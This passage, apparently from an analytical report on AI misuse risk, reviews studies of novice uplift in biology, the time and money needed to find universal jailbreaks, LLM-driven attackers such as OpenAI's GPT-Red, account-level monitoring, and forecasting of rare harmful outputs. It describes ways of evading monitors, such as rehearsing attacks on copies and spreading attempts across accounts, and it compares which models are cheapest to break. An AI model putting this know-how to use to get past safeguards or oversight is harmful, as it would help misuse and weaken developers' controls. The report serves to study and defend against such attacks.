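Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, for example, they scored 27.7%, experts scored 22.2%, and novices with only the internet scored 5.1%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The result shows that a novice with a model can produce better answers given enough time, but not that the novice knows more than an expert.

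Models gave no advantage on one task set, a long design exercise, where people with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it.

AISI also tested another written task, producing a protocol (step-by-step instructions for laboratory work). Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI does not give the success rates. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would mean that 34% of the group using models did, and if 40% had succeeded, 76%.

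### When the model does better alone

Models working alone often outscored novices using them. On a test of molecular biology techniques, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. The novices had the question in front of them, plenty of time and access to strong models. Many would probably have scored higher by giving the whole question to the best model and copying its answer.

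Participants' choice of model may explain part of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of the messages, more than any other model, and the rest were spread over many models of varying quality. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that people trusted the models too little. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

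Deferring to the model is a good strategy only when the model is right, and novices are poor judges of whether it is. When people with models said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 45% on average. People without models scored about 35% at the same level of confidence.

The gap did not appear on every test. On a test about working with pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3%, while models alone averaged 41.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. That exam is weak evidence that novices improve on what models do alone, because their score amounts to five right answers out of 18. A few participants had also found questions from the exam posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

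Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting information despite the models' safeguards. The figure comes from software, including language models, that searched participants' written comments for signs of difficulty, and it includes anyone who didn't mention the subject. The same analysis found refusals by a model in the comments of 22.1% of people in the internet-only condition, who had no model, so the coding may not be very reliable. The figure suggests that safeguards did not stop most participants with models, but it can't show how often safeguards hindered them.

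### The same gap on harmless questions

People also leave some of a model's ability unused on questions that no safeguard would block. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave online workers questions on maths, physics and morals, with a chatbot to help answer them. They also put the same 396 questions directly to the two models behind the chatbot, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, 50 times each.

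On the maths questions, people using GPT-4o did better than people on their own but worse than GPT-4o on its own. Across all subjects, adding a person lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on 57% of the questions and raised it on 15%. GPT-4o alone beat Llama alone by an average of 25 percentage points, but people using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only five to nine points.

To find out why, Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which a person using GPT-4o got a question wrong, even though the model had answered it correctly all 50 times on its own. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. So in nearly two thirds of them, the person never received a clear correct answer.

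The main reason was that people asked a related but different question, often leaving out information needed to solve the problem. In 69% of these conversations, the person didn't closely restate the question on the screen in their first real request. GPT-4o sorted the conversations itself, so the percentages are approximate. The workers earned only a ten-cent bonus per correct answer, and someone with a serious purpose would probably take more care.

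Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that GPT-4o almost always got wrong on its own but that a person using it got right. In about half of those conversations, GPT-4o had given the right answer, perhaps because of how the person asked.

In both studies the researchers wrote the question, so participants did not have to work out what to ask. The experiments therefore probably understate how much ability people leave unused in ordinary life.

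### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether models help people carry out laboratory tasks, which takes more than a good written answer. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups, one with only the internet and the other with the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models, then spent 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

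The participants worked on five tasks that involved no human pathogens. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to catch dangerous requests, so these filters cannot explain the results.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

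After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a small harm and a substantial benefit, but it makes a gain as large as the one on Zhang and colleagues' written questions unlikely, at least for models of that period.

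People with models got further through the work than the internet group. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the group with models had a higher completion rate. In a cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why models that do so well on benchmarks helped novices so little. First, novices may lack background knowledge. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask next or notice that an answer is wrong. Second, novices may lack prompting skill, which four hours of training may not have been enough to teach.

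The way people used the models shows signs of the second problem. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded an image. According to AISI, models had begun to outperform experts at troubleshooting laboratory work from images by mid-2025, so these participants left a potentially useful ability untried. But people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and neither were people who used the models more heavily.

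By contrast, AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices who interacted more with the model during an experiment were more likely to succeed. The two findings may not conflict, because Hong and colleagues' estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit from heavier use. In any case, people decided for themselves how much to use the models, and they may have asked more questions either because they were stuck or because they were making progress and had reached a new step.

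Some failures had little to do with how people prompted the models. In one task, the models had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, and they frequently got both wrong. People using models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials about equally often. Better prompts might not have fixed this, although better tools or a newer model might.

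A lack of hands-on skill is another barrier. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues think demonstrations may be better than text for teaching some laboratory skills, such as keeping samples uncontaminated and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. However, growing cells depends heavily on these skills, and far more people than expected managed it, even without a model. The trial therefore can't show how much of the overall failure was due to a lack of practical skill rather than a lack of knowledge.

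The researchers had also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which someone working alone would have to obtain.

### Whether an agent could do the asking

If people waste a model's ability by asking badly, an agent that turns their vague goals into good requests might recover that ability. A prompt optimizer such as GEPA would not be enough, because it needs a clear task and a scoring method, which a novice may be unable to supply.

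A result from Chang and colleagues suggests that a model can prompt well if it has the whole question. They wanted a cheap substitute for human participants, so they gave GPT-4o each question and had it play the user. It reached the right answer much more often than real users did because it didn't make their mistakes. The researchers treated this as a flaw and trained GPT-4o on real conversations to make it more like a person. The test is an imperfect guide to what an agent could do for a novice, since GPT-4o may already have been able to answer some of the questions itself.

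A model can also make a request worse by rewriting it without information about what the person wants. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 experiment in which 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture using an image generator. One group used DALL-E 2, another used the newer DALL-E 3, and a third used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their requests without their knowledge.

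People using DALL-E 3 matched a target picture somewhat more closely than people using DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the requests written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, they got only about half of the improvement. The other half came from people adapting their requests to the newer model, mostly by trial and error. When GPT-4 automatically rewrote people's requests, 58% of the total improvement was lost. GPT-4 often added unnecessary details or subtly changed the meaning, and it had only the person's words, not the target picture.

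Newer models would probably rewrite requests better than GPT-4 did in 2023, but they still could not guess a detail the user had left out. An agent could ask for that detail. It could also send several versions of the request to the strongest model, compare the answers and explain to the user why one is better.

Such an agent could plausibly close much of the gap on written tests, where the question contains everything the model needs. On Zhang and colleagues' molecular biology test, novices would score about 24 points higher if they matched the models' own score. The agent would be less reliable for a person who can't say what a good result looks like, because it would have no sound way to choose between answers.

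An agent could do much less to make up for a lack of hands-on skill. It can find the right video or spot a mistake in a photo, but the user still has to practise and do the work. In the formula for discovery cost, the agent lowers g, the cost of proposing a trial, but v, the cost of checking, remains high if only an experiment can show whether the answer is right. Hong and colleagues warn that their estimate does not cover models combined with extra tools, such as systems that automate laboratory work, which could reduce the need for practical skill.

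Someone who knows exactly what a model can do, and how to get it to do it, may still lack the hands-on skill to carry out its instructions. The need for that skill can protect people from the same hazards that obscurity does, but it is a separate barrier that easier prompt search would not remove.

### The missing trial arm

None of these biology studies included a group of novices working through an agent of this kind. A trial could test the idea by randomly assigning people to four groups, all with access to the internet:

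- one with no model;
- one with an ordinary chat window;
- one with an agent that asks about the person's goal, writes the requests and checks the answers;
- one with written advice that experts have already obtained from the model.

The last group, which receives advice that experts obtained from the model, would show roughly how much users could gain from better prompting. If the agent group did as well, the agent would have overcome most of the novices' difficulty with prompting. If even the group with expert-obtained advice did no better in the laboratory than the group with a chat window, the main obstacle would be either practical skill or the limits of the model's knowledge.

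All three AI-assisted groups would need the same underlying model. The chat and agent groups would also need the same computing budget, since an agent that makes hundreds of extra attempts could do better without asking better questions. Participants should start from a general goal instead of a finished question, and the researchers should score both their written plans and their laboratory results. The tasks could be harmless ones that require similar skills.

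If 6% of people with a chat window completed a difficult sequence, the trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that an agent had doubled the rate. Those groups would be more than four times the size of Hong and colleagues'. Counting how many steps each person completed would reduce the number needed.

Researchers could test part of the idea much more easily by adapting Jahani and colleagues' method. They could take requests that novices have already written, have an agent write its own requests for the same tasks, and run both sets on one model. Experts could then score the answers without knowing who wrote the requests. This would show whether the agent writes better requests, separately from how people use the answers. Zhang and colleagues' platform logged nearly all participants' queries, so researchers would not need to recruit more novices.

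## Automated attacks on guarded abilities

An attacker who wants a guarded ability already knows it exists, and has to find a *jailbreak*, an input that gets past the model's refusals and filters. A *universal* jailbreak works across many harmful requests, which makes it far more useful, since serious misuse would take many questions.

The formula for discovery cost still applies, with q as the chance that one trial finds a working jailbreak. But here the developer is trying to lower q, whereas no one was trying to stop GEPA from finding better maths prompts.

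### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. They extract answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. On some systems, though, finding one now takes much longer. When AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system and more than 7 hours to jailbreak the later one. A publicly known jailbreak worked on the earlier system, but the later one required a new jailbreak.

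At an assumed $200 an hour for the expert, the cost rose from about $33 to $1,400. A serious group could easily pay that, but it would first have to find someone with the skill. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. AISI also points out that it measured how long it took to make the model comply, which doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers.

AISI attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection. Companies added new kinds of safety training and separate monitors that check conversations in real time, and put more work into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

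### Where the guards are weak

Those seven hours apply to one system and one heavily defended topic. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gave more figures in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). He reported that his team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes to jailbreak it for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Davies calls time a rough measure, but its imprecision is unlikely to explain differences this large.

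The gap between topics exists partly because a company may build a monitor for only one kind of misuse. Topics with few harmless uses are also easier to block without annoying ordinary customers. Even within a defended topic, AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report published in The Indian Express, says Davies's team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This suggests that strong guards had spread beyond biology, since a few months earlier other topics had taken about 10 minutes on the model Davies described. It can't show whether the time for biological misuse has kept rising, because the team's test was about hacking.

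Safeguards on open-weight models have improved much less. Anyone with the weights can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate monitor. According to the published summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Open models also limit how long a guard on a closed model is useful. In 2026, AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. An attacker who can't get past a closed model's guard may therefore only have to wait until an open model catches up, though defenders can use those months to prepare.

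### What an automated search costs

AISI's figures measure skilled people's time. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, priced a search that needs much less skill. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software that can combine them into more than 100 million different attacks. In July 2026, they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four leading models.

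The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these five areas. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives minimum costs for the two models on which the search found nothing.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
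|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

About one random attack in 16 was universal on Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 3/K rule used earlier for failed attempts puts the rate for the other two models below 0.3%. Once somebody has built the software, a person with no knowledge of jailbreaks could run this search for less than $300.

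That ceiling applies only to the fixed attacks that Timm and colleagues tested. They left out the often more powerful methods that query a model repeatedly and adapt to its responses. They describe their test as a minimum standard that a secure model should pass, and passing it doesn't make a model secure. The older GPT-5.5 also passed, and it was probably the chatbot that AISI's experts broke in six hours.

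Expert guidance made attacks on the two weaker models much more likely to be universal. On Grok 4.5, about 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Both kinds of search did well and badly in the same areas (a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and area), so the experts did not find different weaknesses. They mainly knew which techniques to leave out. That knowledge is easy to write down, so anyone who gets hold of it could start with the higher success rate.

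New versions of a model don't always have better safeguards. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

Attackers can also choose which model to attack. If several models have the ability they want, they need to break only the one with the weakest guard, which here cost $58. A developer that spends heavily on safeguards protects its own model, but attackers can get the same help elsewhere if a capable competitor is easy to break.

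### When the attacker is a stronger model

Language models can also design the attacks, so an attack's success may depend on how good the attacking model is. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* with more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were 22 open models, which the researchers had first modified to stop them refusing requests. The 29 targets ranged from a one-billion-parameter model to commercial reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3.

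Each attacker tried 50 harmful requests, using up to four methods that imitate human red-teamers. It had up to 25 attempts at each request, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. For each pair, the researchers used the result of the most successful method, so the success rates describe a persistent attacker.

They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and defined the *capability gap* as

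gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a few points can represent a large difference. A gap of zero means that the two models score the same. For each target, the researchers fitted a line relating the gap to the attack success rate. The median line was

logit(success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Converted back into percentages, this gives an attacker a success rate of about 7% on the harmful requests at a gap of −1, 31% at 0 and 72% at +1. If the target scores 73% on MMLU-Pro, these gaps correspond to attackers that score 50%, 73% and 88%.

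The target is the same in all three cases. If its developer leaves the guard unchanged, attacks become more successful because better attacking models come out. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open model.

They also used the line to forecast how human red-teamers would do against future models, assuming that a person scores 89.8%. By the formula, a target would have to score about 96% to reduce that person's success rate to 7%. The forecast is speculative because it treats people as if they were language models with the same test score, and because a few faulty test questions could change the gap a lot near the top of the scale.

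Judging the answers mattered less than generating good attacks. With the attacker fixed, a better judge made almost no difference to whether any of the 25 attempts worked. It only helped to pick out the best attempt. An attacker who can try everything can therefore use a judge that needs little compute during the search and sort the results afterwards.

Attack success correlated more strongly with multiple-choice scores in the social sciences, including psychology, than with those in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion may be part of the skill, though the correlation can't prove it.

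### Why a smarter model may be no safer

AISI found little sign that greater capability protects models from attack, although the formula might suggest it would. Using data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, it compared each model's robustness with its score on the science benchmark GPQA. The R² was 0.097, meaning capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies says more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but the difference was small compared with the fortyfold increase he attributes to deliberate investment by companies.

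The two findings are compatible because they mostly concern different changes. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate line for each target, so the target's score is constant along each line, and the slope of 1.73 shows what happens as the attacker improves. AISI's figure concerns what happens as the target improves.

Panfilov and colleagues also found that more capable targets were harder to break (R² = 0.83), which is in some tension with AISI's finding. But that figure excludes four early Llama models that were much more robust than their test scores would predict, probably because of Meta's safety training. These models are the clearest cases of a guard that doesn't depend on capability, so excluding them makes capability look more important. The wide range of targets has the same effect, since a trend is easier to see between a tiny model and a frontier one than among similar models.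 AISI also used human attackers, who can invent an approach for a particular model, whereas Panfilov and colleagues relied on four set methods.

Attackers therefore benefit more directly from general progress than defenders do. A stronger open model is a better attacker once somebody has removed its refusals, but commercial models become much harder to break mainly when their developers pay for better safeguards. AISI adds that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if the weaker model monitoring it can't follow the conversation.

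### Attacking a model in order to train it

A developer can run automated attacks on its own models before anyone else does. In July 2026, OpenAI described an attacking model built for this purpose. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report training it mainly on *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI agent will follow them instead of its user's. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim, and the ability being exploited, such as sending a file, is ordinary. But the search problem is similar, because in both cases the attacker must find an input that makes the model ignore its training.

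GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned through *self-play*, in which attacker and defenders train against each other:

1. The program chooses a task, a defending model and a goal for GPT-Red, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises it until it is ready to submit a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker couldn't reach.
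4. The defender meets the final attack while working on its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.
5. Training updates both models, and the cycle starts again.

As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. In early trials with a single defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training against many defenders made it look for each one's weaknesses. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model, and calls it the largest documented safety training run.

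Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker could query the defender more times. Wallace and colleagues found that, for the same number of queries, attempts that built on earlier results worked better than independent ones, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. Training the attacker also helped. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress.

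In scenarios from a 2025 competition, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human red-teamers when it had to write an attack without testing it first. It did better when it could query the defender, and GPT-Red did best. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their curve might not account for a model trained specifically to attack. GPT-Red seems to be such a model, since its extra skill came from that training rather than from greater general ability.

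OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's attacks on the finished model succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.1 had resisted 5.2% of attacks in one difficult class, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.6 did less well against attacks chosen for their strength. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, more than 90% of some of the strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, released in August 2025, and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in tests that OpenAI had deliberately kept out of training, which included a whole field of work (coding agents).

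These are OpenAI's own measurements, and GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same model that tested it. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set written by people for the 2025 competition, which is a better independent check. But those people were attacking older models, and someone who could study GPT-5.6 itself might do better.

GPT-Red also had less practice with ordinary jailbreaks, long conversations and images, so its results are weaker evidence about access to hazardous knowledge. OpenAI tested that access with a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent processors, according to its safety documentation for GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that computing would cost over a million dollars. OpenAI continues the search while the model is in use, and fixes and retests the gaps people report.

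The results for the next model suggest that further gains were possible. OpenAI reports that in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. It attributes the improvement to new training techniques, and says it also checks Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds so that old weaknesses don't return.

A developer has several advantages in this kind of search. It can start before release, train its model on whatever it finds, and give its attacker information that outsiders rarely get. GPT-Red often had access to the defender's full record of its work and the probabilities it assigned to its words. OpenAI is keeping GPT-Red private, and its researchers told MIT Technology Review that copying it would not be trivial. They also said that people still find attacks it misses.

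### Making the search visible

Automation can defeat strong guards too. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. But such searches usually need many queries. In the session that The Indian Express describes, AISI's testers sent thousands of automated prompts before a chatbot gave instructions for a biological weapon. A company is much more likely to notice such a search if it looks at the whole series of prompts rather than one at a time.

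Suppose that one prompt in a million is part of an attack, and that a filter flags half of those prompts and one in 1,000 ordinary ones. The filter will flag about 2,000 harmless prompts for each attack prompt it catches. No company could investigate every flag or ban every customer who triggered one.

Counting flags by account makes the difference much clearer. A customer who sends 1,000 ordinary prompts a month will get one flag on average, while someone running an automated search will have ten after about 20 prompts. If harmless flags were spread at random, only about one customer in nine million would get ten in a month. But they would cluster, because biologists and security engineers often ask about sensitive subjects. A company would need a way to verify those customers, or it would lock out many of the people with the best reasons to ask.

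Now suppose the company closes an account after ten flags. If one attack in 10,000 works and each trial costs ten cents, the search would cost about $1,000 without monitoring. With monitoring, each account lasts about 20 trials, so the attacker needs around 500 accounts. At $20 each, the accounts add $10,000 to the cost. If the company can also link the accounts, for example through payment details, it can close many at once and raise the cost further.

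Monitoring adds far less when the guard is weak. If one attack in 16 works, as in the random search on Grok 4.5, the attacker would typically succeed after about eight flags, without losing the account. Strong filters and monitoring reinforce each other because filters force the attacker to make more attempts, and each attempt is another chance to detect him.

OpenAI says it improved Astra's safeguards so that they make better use of context from several conversations, and that it handles accounts it considers higher risk more conservatively. It also trained the model so that the company can make it refuse a broader range of requests from flagged users. These statements don't show what share of searches the company catches.

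An attacker can avoid attention by developing its attack away from the real target. GPT-Red did this when it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised in a simulation, where the real agent's operator could not have seen its attempts. It then used the finished attack on the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

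This works only if the copy is close enough to the real system. Wallace and colleagues took attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had found against one defender and tried them on eight others. Many did not transfer. Someone who practises on an open model might still need many queries to adapt an attack to a commercial one, which would give the company another chance to notice.

Monitoring is also less useful once a jailbreak is circulating, because a person who copies it needs only a few prompts. The developer then has to repair the weakness quickly. Repairs seem to help against exact copies. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the published techniques they used because they expected companies to have blocked the widely shared versions. But the method behind a jailbreak can survive such a repair.

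Monitoring depends on knowing what to look for. A company can flag questions about pathogens or malware because it already regards those subjects as dangerous. Someone exploring an ability that nobody has recognised as hazardous would trigger few flags, and the prompts would look like ordinary use. Monitoring can make a guarded ability hard to reach, but it does little to protect an obscure one until defenders have found it.

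## Forecasting how long an ability stays undiscovered

A developer that leaves an ability obscure is relying on nobody finding it before a defence is ready. To judge how likely that is, the developer has to estimate how often the ability appears, how many trials people and programs will run, and what each trial will cost in a few years. Researchers have made the most progress on the first of these.

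### Rare answers in large numbers

Before release, a developer typically tests a model on hundreds or thousands of queries. After release, users may send billions a day. An answer that turns up once in a million queries will probably not appear in a test of 1,000, but at that volume it will appear thousands of times a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to predict such answers from small tests.

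Forecasts rely on the *elicitation probability* of a query, which is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. A test that samples one answer per query records only whether the behaviour appeared, so two queries that both drew a refusal look the same, even though one might draw a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a billion. Measuring the probability shows which failed queries were most likely to work.

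From these probabilities, Jones and colleagues forecast:

- the *worst-query risk*, which is the largest elicitation probability among n queries;
- the *behaviour frequency*, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%;
- the *aggregate risk*, which is the chance of at least one bad answer if someone sends each of the n queries once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

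The aggregate risk can be high even if no single query works well, because small chances add up over many queries.

### Why the worst query gets worse at a steady rate

Jones and colleagues found that as the number of queries grows, −log of the largest elicitation probability falls roughly as a power of n:

−log p = C · n^(−k)

Here C and k are constants that depend on the model and the behaviour. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log p by the same fraction.

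Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the best of 100 queries works once in a million attempts, and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000. In natural logarithms, −log p has dropped from 13.8 to 9.2, which is a fall of one third. The forecast assumes that it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase:

| Queries | Largest elicitation probability | −log p | −log(−log p) |
|---|---|---|---|
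| 100 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 |

A developer that tested 1,000 queries would probably have seen no bad answer. Among 100,000 queries of the same kind, it should expect one that produces a bad answer about once in 60 attempts. The same curve also gives the behaviour frequency, which is that about one query in 51,000 would produce a bad answer at least 1% of the time.

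The reason to expect this pattern comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest of many measurements, such as the worst flood in a century. Averages of many measurements tend towards a bell curve almost regardless of what people are measuring. Similarly, if the distribution of the largest of many independent measurements converges after suitable rescaling, it approaches one of only three types.

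One of these, the Gumbel distribution, applies when high values thin out exponentially, meaning that each fixed step up makes them rarer by the same factor. Jones and colleagues give every query the score −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. If high scores thin out this way, each tenfold increase in queries raises the top score by a fixed amount, 0.41 in the table. Adding a fixed amount to the score multiplies −log p by a fixed fraction, which produces the power law.

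The theorem does not determine which of the three types applies. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with training, where a language model's average error falls as a power of the computation spent. Generating more queries and keeping the best one is also a kind of optimisation, so they expected a similar curve. The analogy is only a reason to try the curve, and whether to trust it depends on how well it predicts.

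The forecast extends a straight line fitted through the ten highest scores in the test. With so few points, luck affects the result a good deal. If the best of the 1,000 queries in the example had a measured probability of three in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.3% instead of 1.7%. If it were three in 10,000, the forecast would be about 6%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

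The main experiment covered information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, then checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest.

In most of these tests, success meant that the target model produced one particular sentence, so the researchers could calculate that sentence's probability directly from the model, without sampling any answers. Someone who could only sample answers and count successes would need several million answers per query to measure a probability of one in a million.

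The forecast of worst-query risk was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for the simpler method. It was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. These misses mostly involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error in the probability was below 0.02.

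The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer might rely on one when deciding to release a model. Even at 34%, the forecast needs a wide safety margin.

Forecasts of behaviour frequency were more accurate. With 1,000 test queries, they were off by a factor of about six on average, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

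A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse by counting any answer that contained a key term as a success. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries, or 500 answers where successes were rare. Forecasts of the risk from the most effective query were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted when that query would work more than half the time. But counting cannot detect probabilities far below one in 500, so the experiment did not test the range where the largest errors occur. An answer containing the key term may also be useless as instructions.

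No test extrapolated to more than 1,000 times the size of the evaluation set. A developer going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for much larger deployments, but checking this would require generating millions or billions of queries.

### Searchers that learn from their failures

Every query in the misuse experiments came from the same instruction, and even the 90,000th made no use of earlier failures. Automated searchers such as GEPA and GPT-Red do build on earlier results, and in OpenAI's tests the advantage of doing so grew with the number of attempts.

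Forecasts from independent queries are therefore probably too low for an adaptive search. If each adaptive query were worth ten independent ones, a searcher with 10,000 queries would find one that works 1.7% of the time instead of 0.2%. If the advantage grows as the search goes on, no fixed correction will be enough.

One untested way to deal with this is to count a whole adaptive search as a single draw. A developer could run 200 separate searches, record the highest elicitation probability each one reaches, and extend the curve from those results. The same statistical theory would apply as long as the searches were independent. Each draw would take far more computation, and the forecast would hold only for that search program.

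The kind of query matters as well as the number. If none of the test prompts had asked a 2022 model to reason step by step, the ten highest scores would not have shown how much that instruction could improve its performance. Jones and colleagues studied only growth in the number of queries, and they say that attackers may adapt and that ordinary users may put a model to new uses.

They also compare forecasting with searching directly for the worst input. A direct search can miss a behaviour by looking at the wrong kind of input, or raise a false alarm by finding an input so rare that it would never come up in practice. The false-alarm objection is weaker when there are attackers, who may run the same search and find the same input.

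Attackers could also use the forecasts to plan their spending. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a strong, expensive model and a weaker, cheaper one for writing attacks on a fixed budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was the better option more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

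### From queries to years

To turn a probability into a length of time, one also needs the number of trials. The simple illustration below, which does not come from any published work, applies the earlier formula for repeated attempts to everyone's trials together:

chance found = 1 − (1 − q)^N

As in the formula for discovery cost, q is the chance that one trial reveals the ability. N is the total number of trials everyone has run so far.

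Suppose that q is one in 10 million, that people run a million trials in the first year, and that the number grows tenfold each year. The total is 1 million after one year, 11 million after two and 111 million after three. The chance that somebody has found the ability is then 10%, 67% and almost 100%. Here is how the result changes with q:

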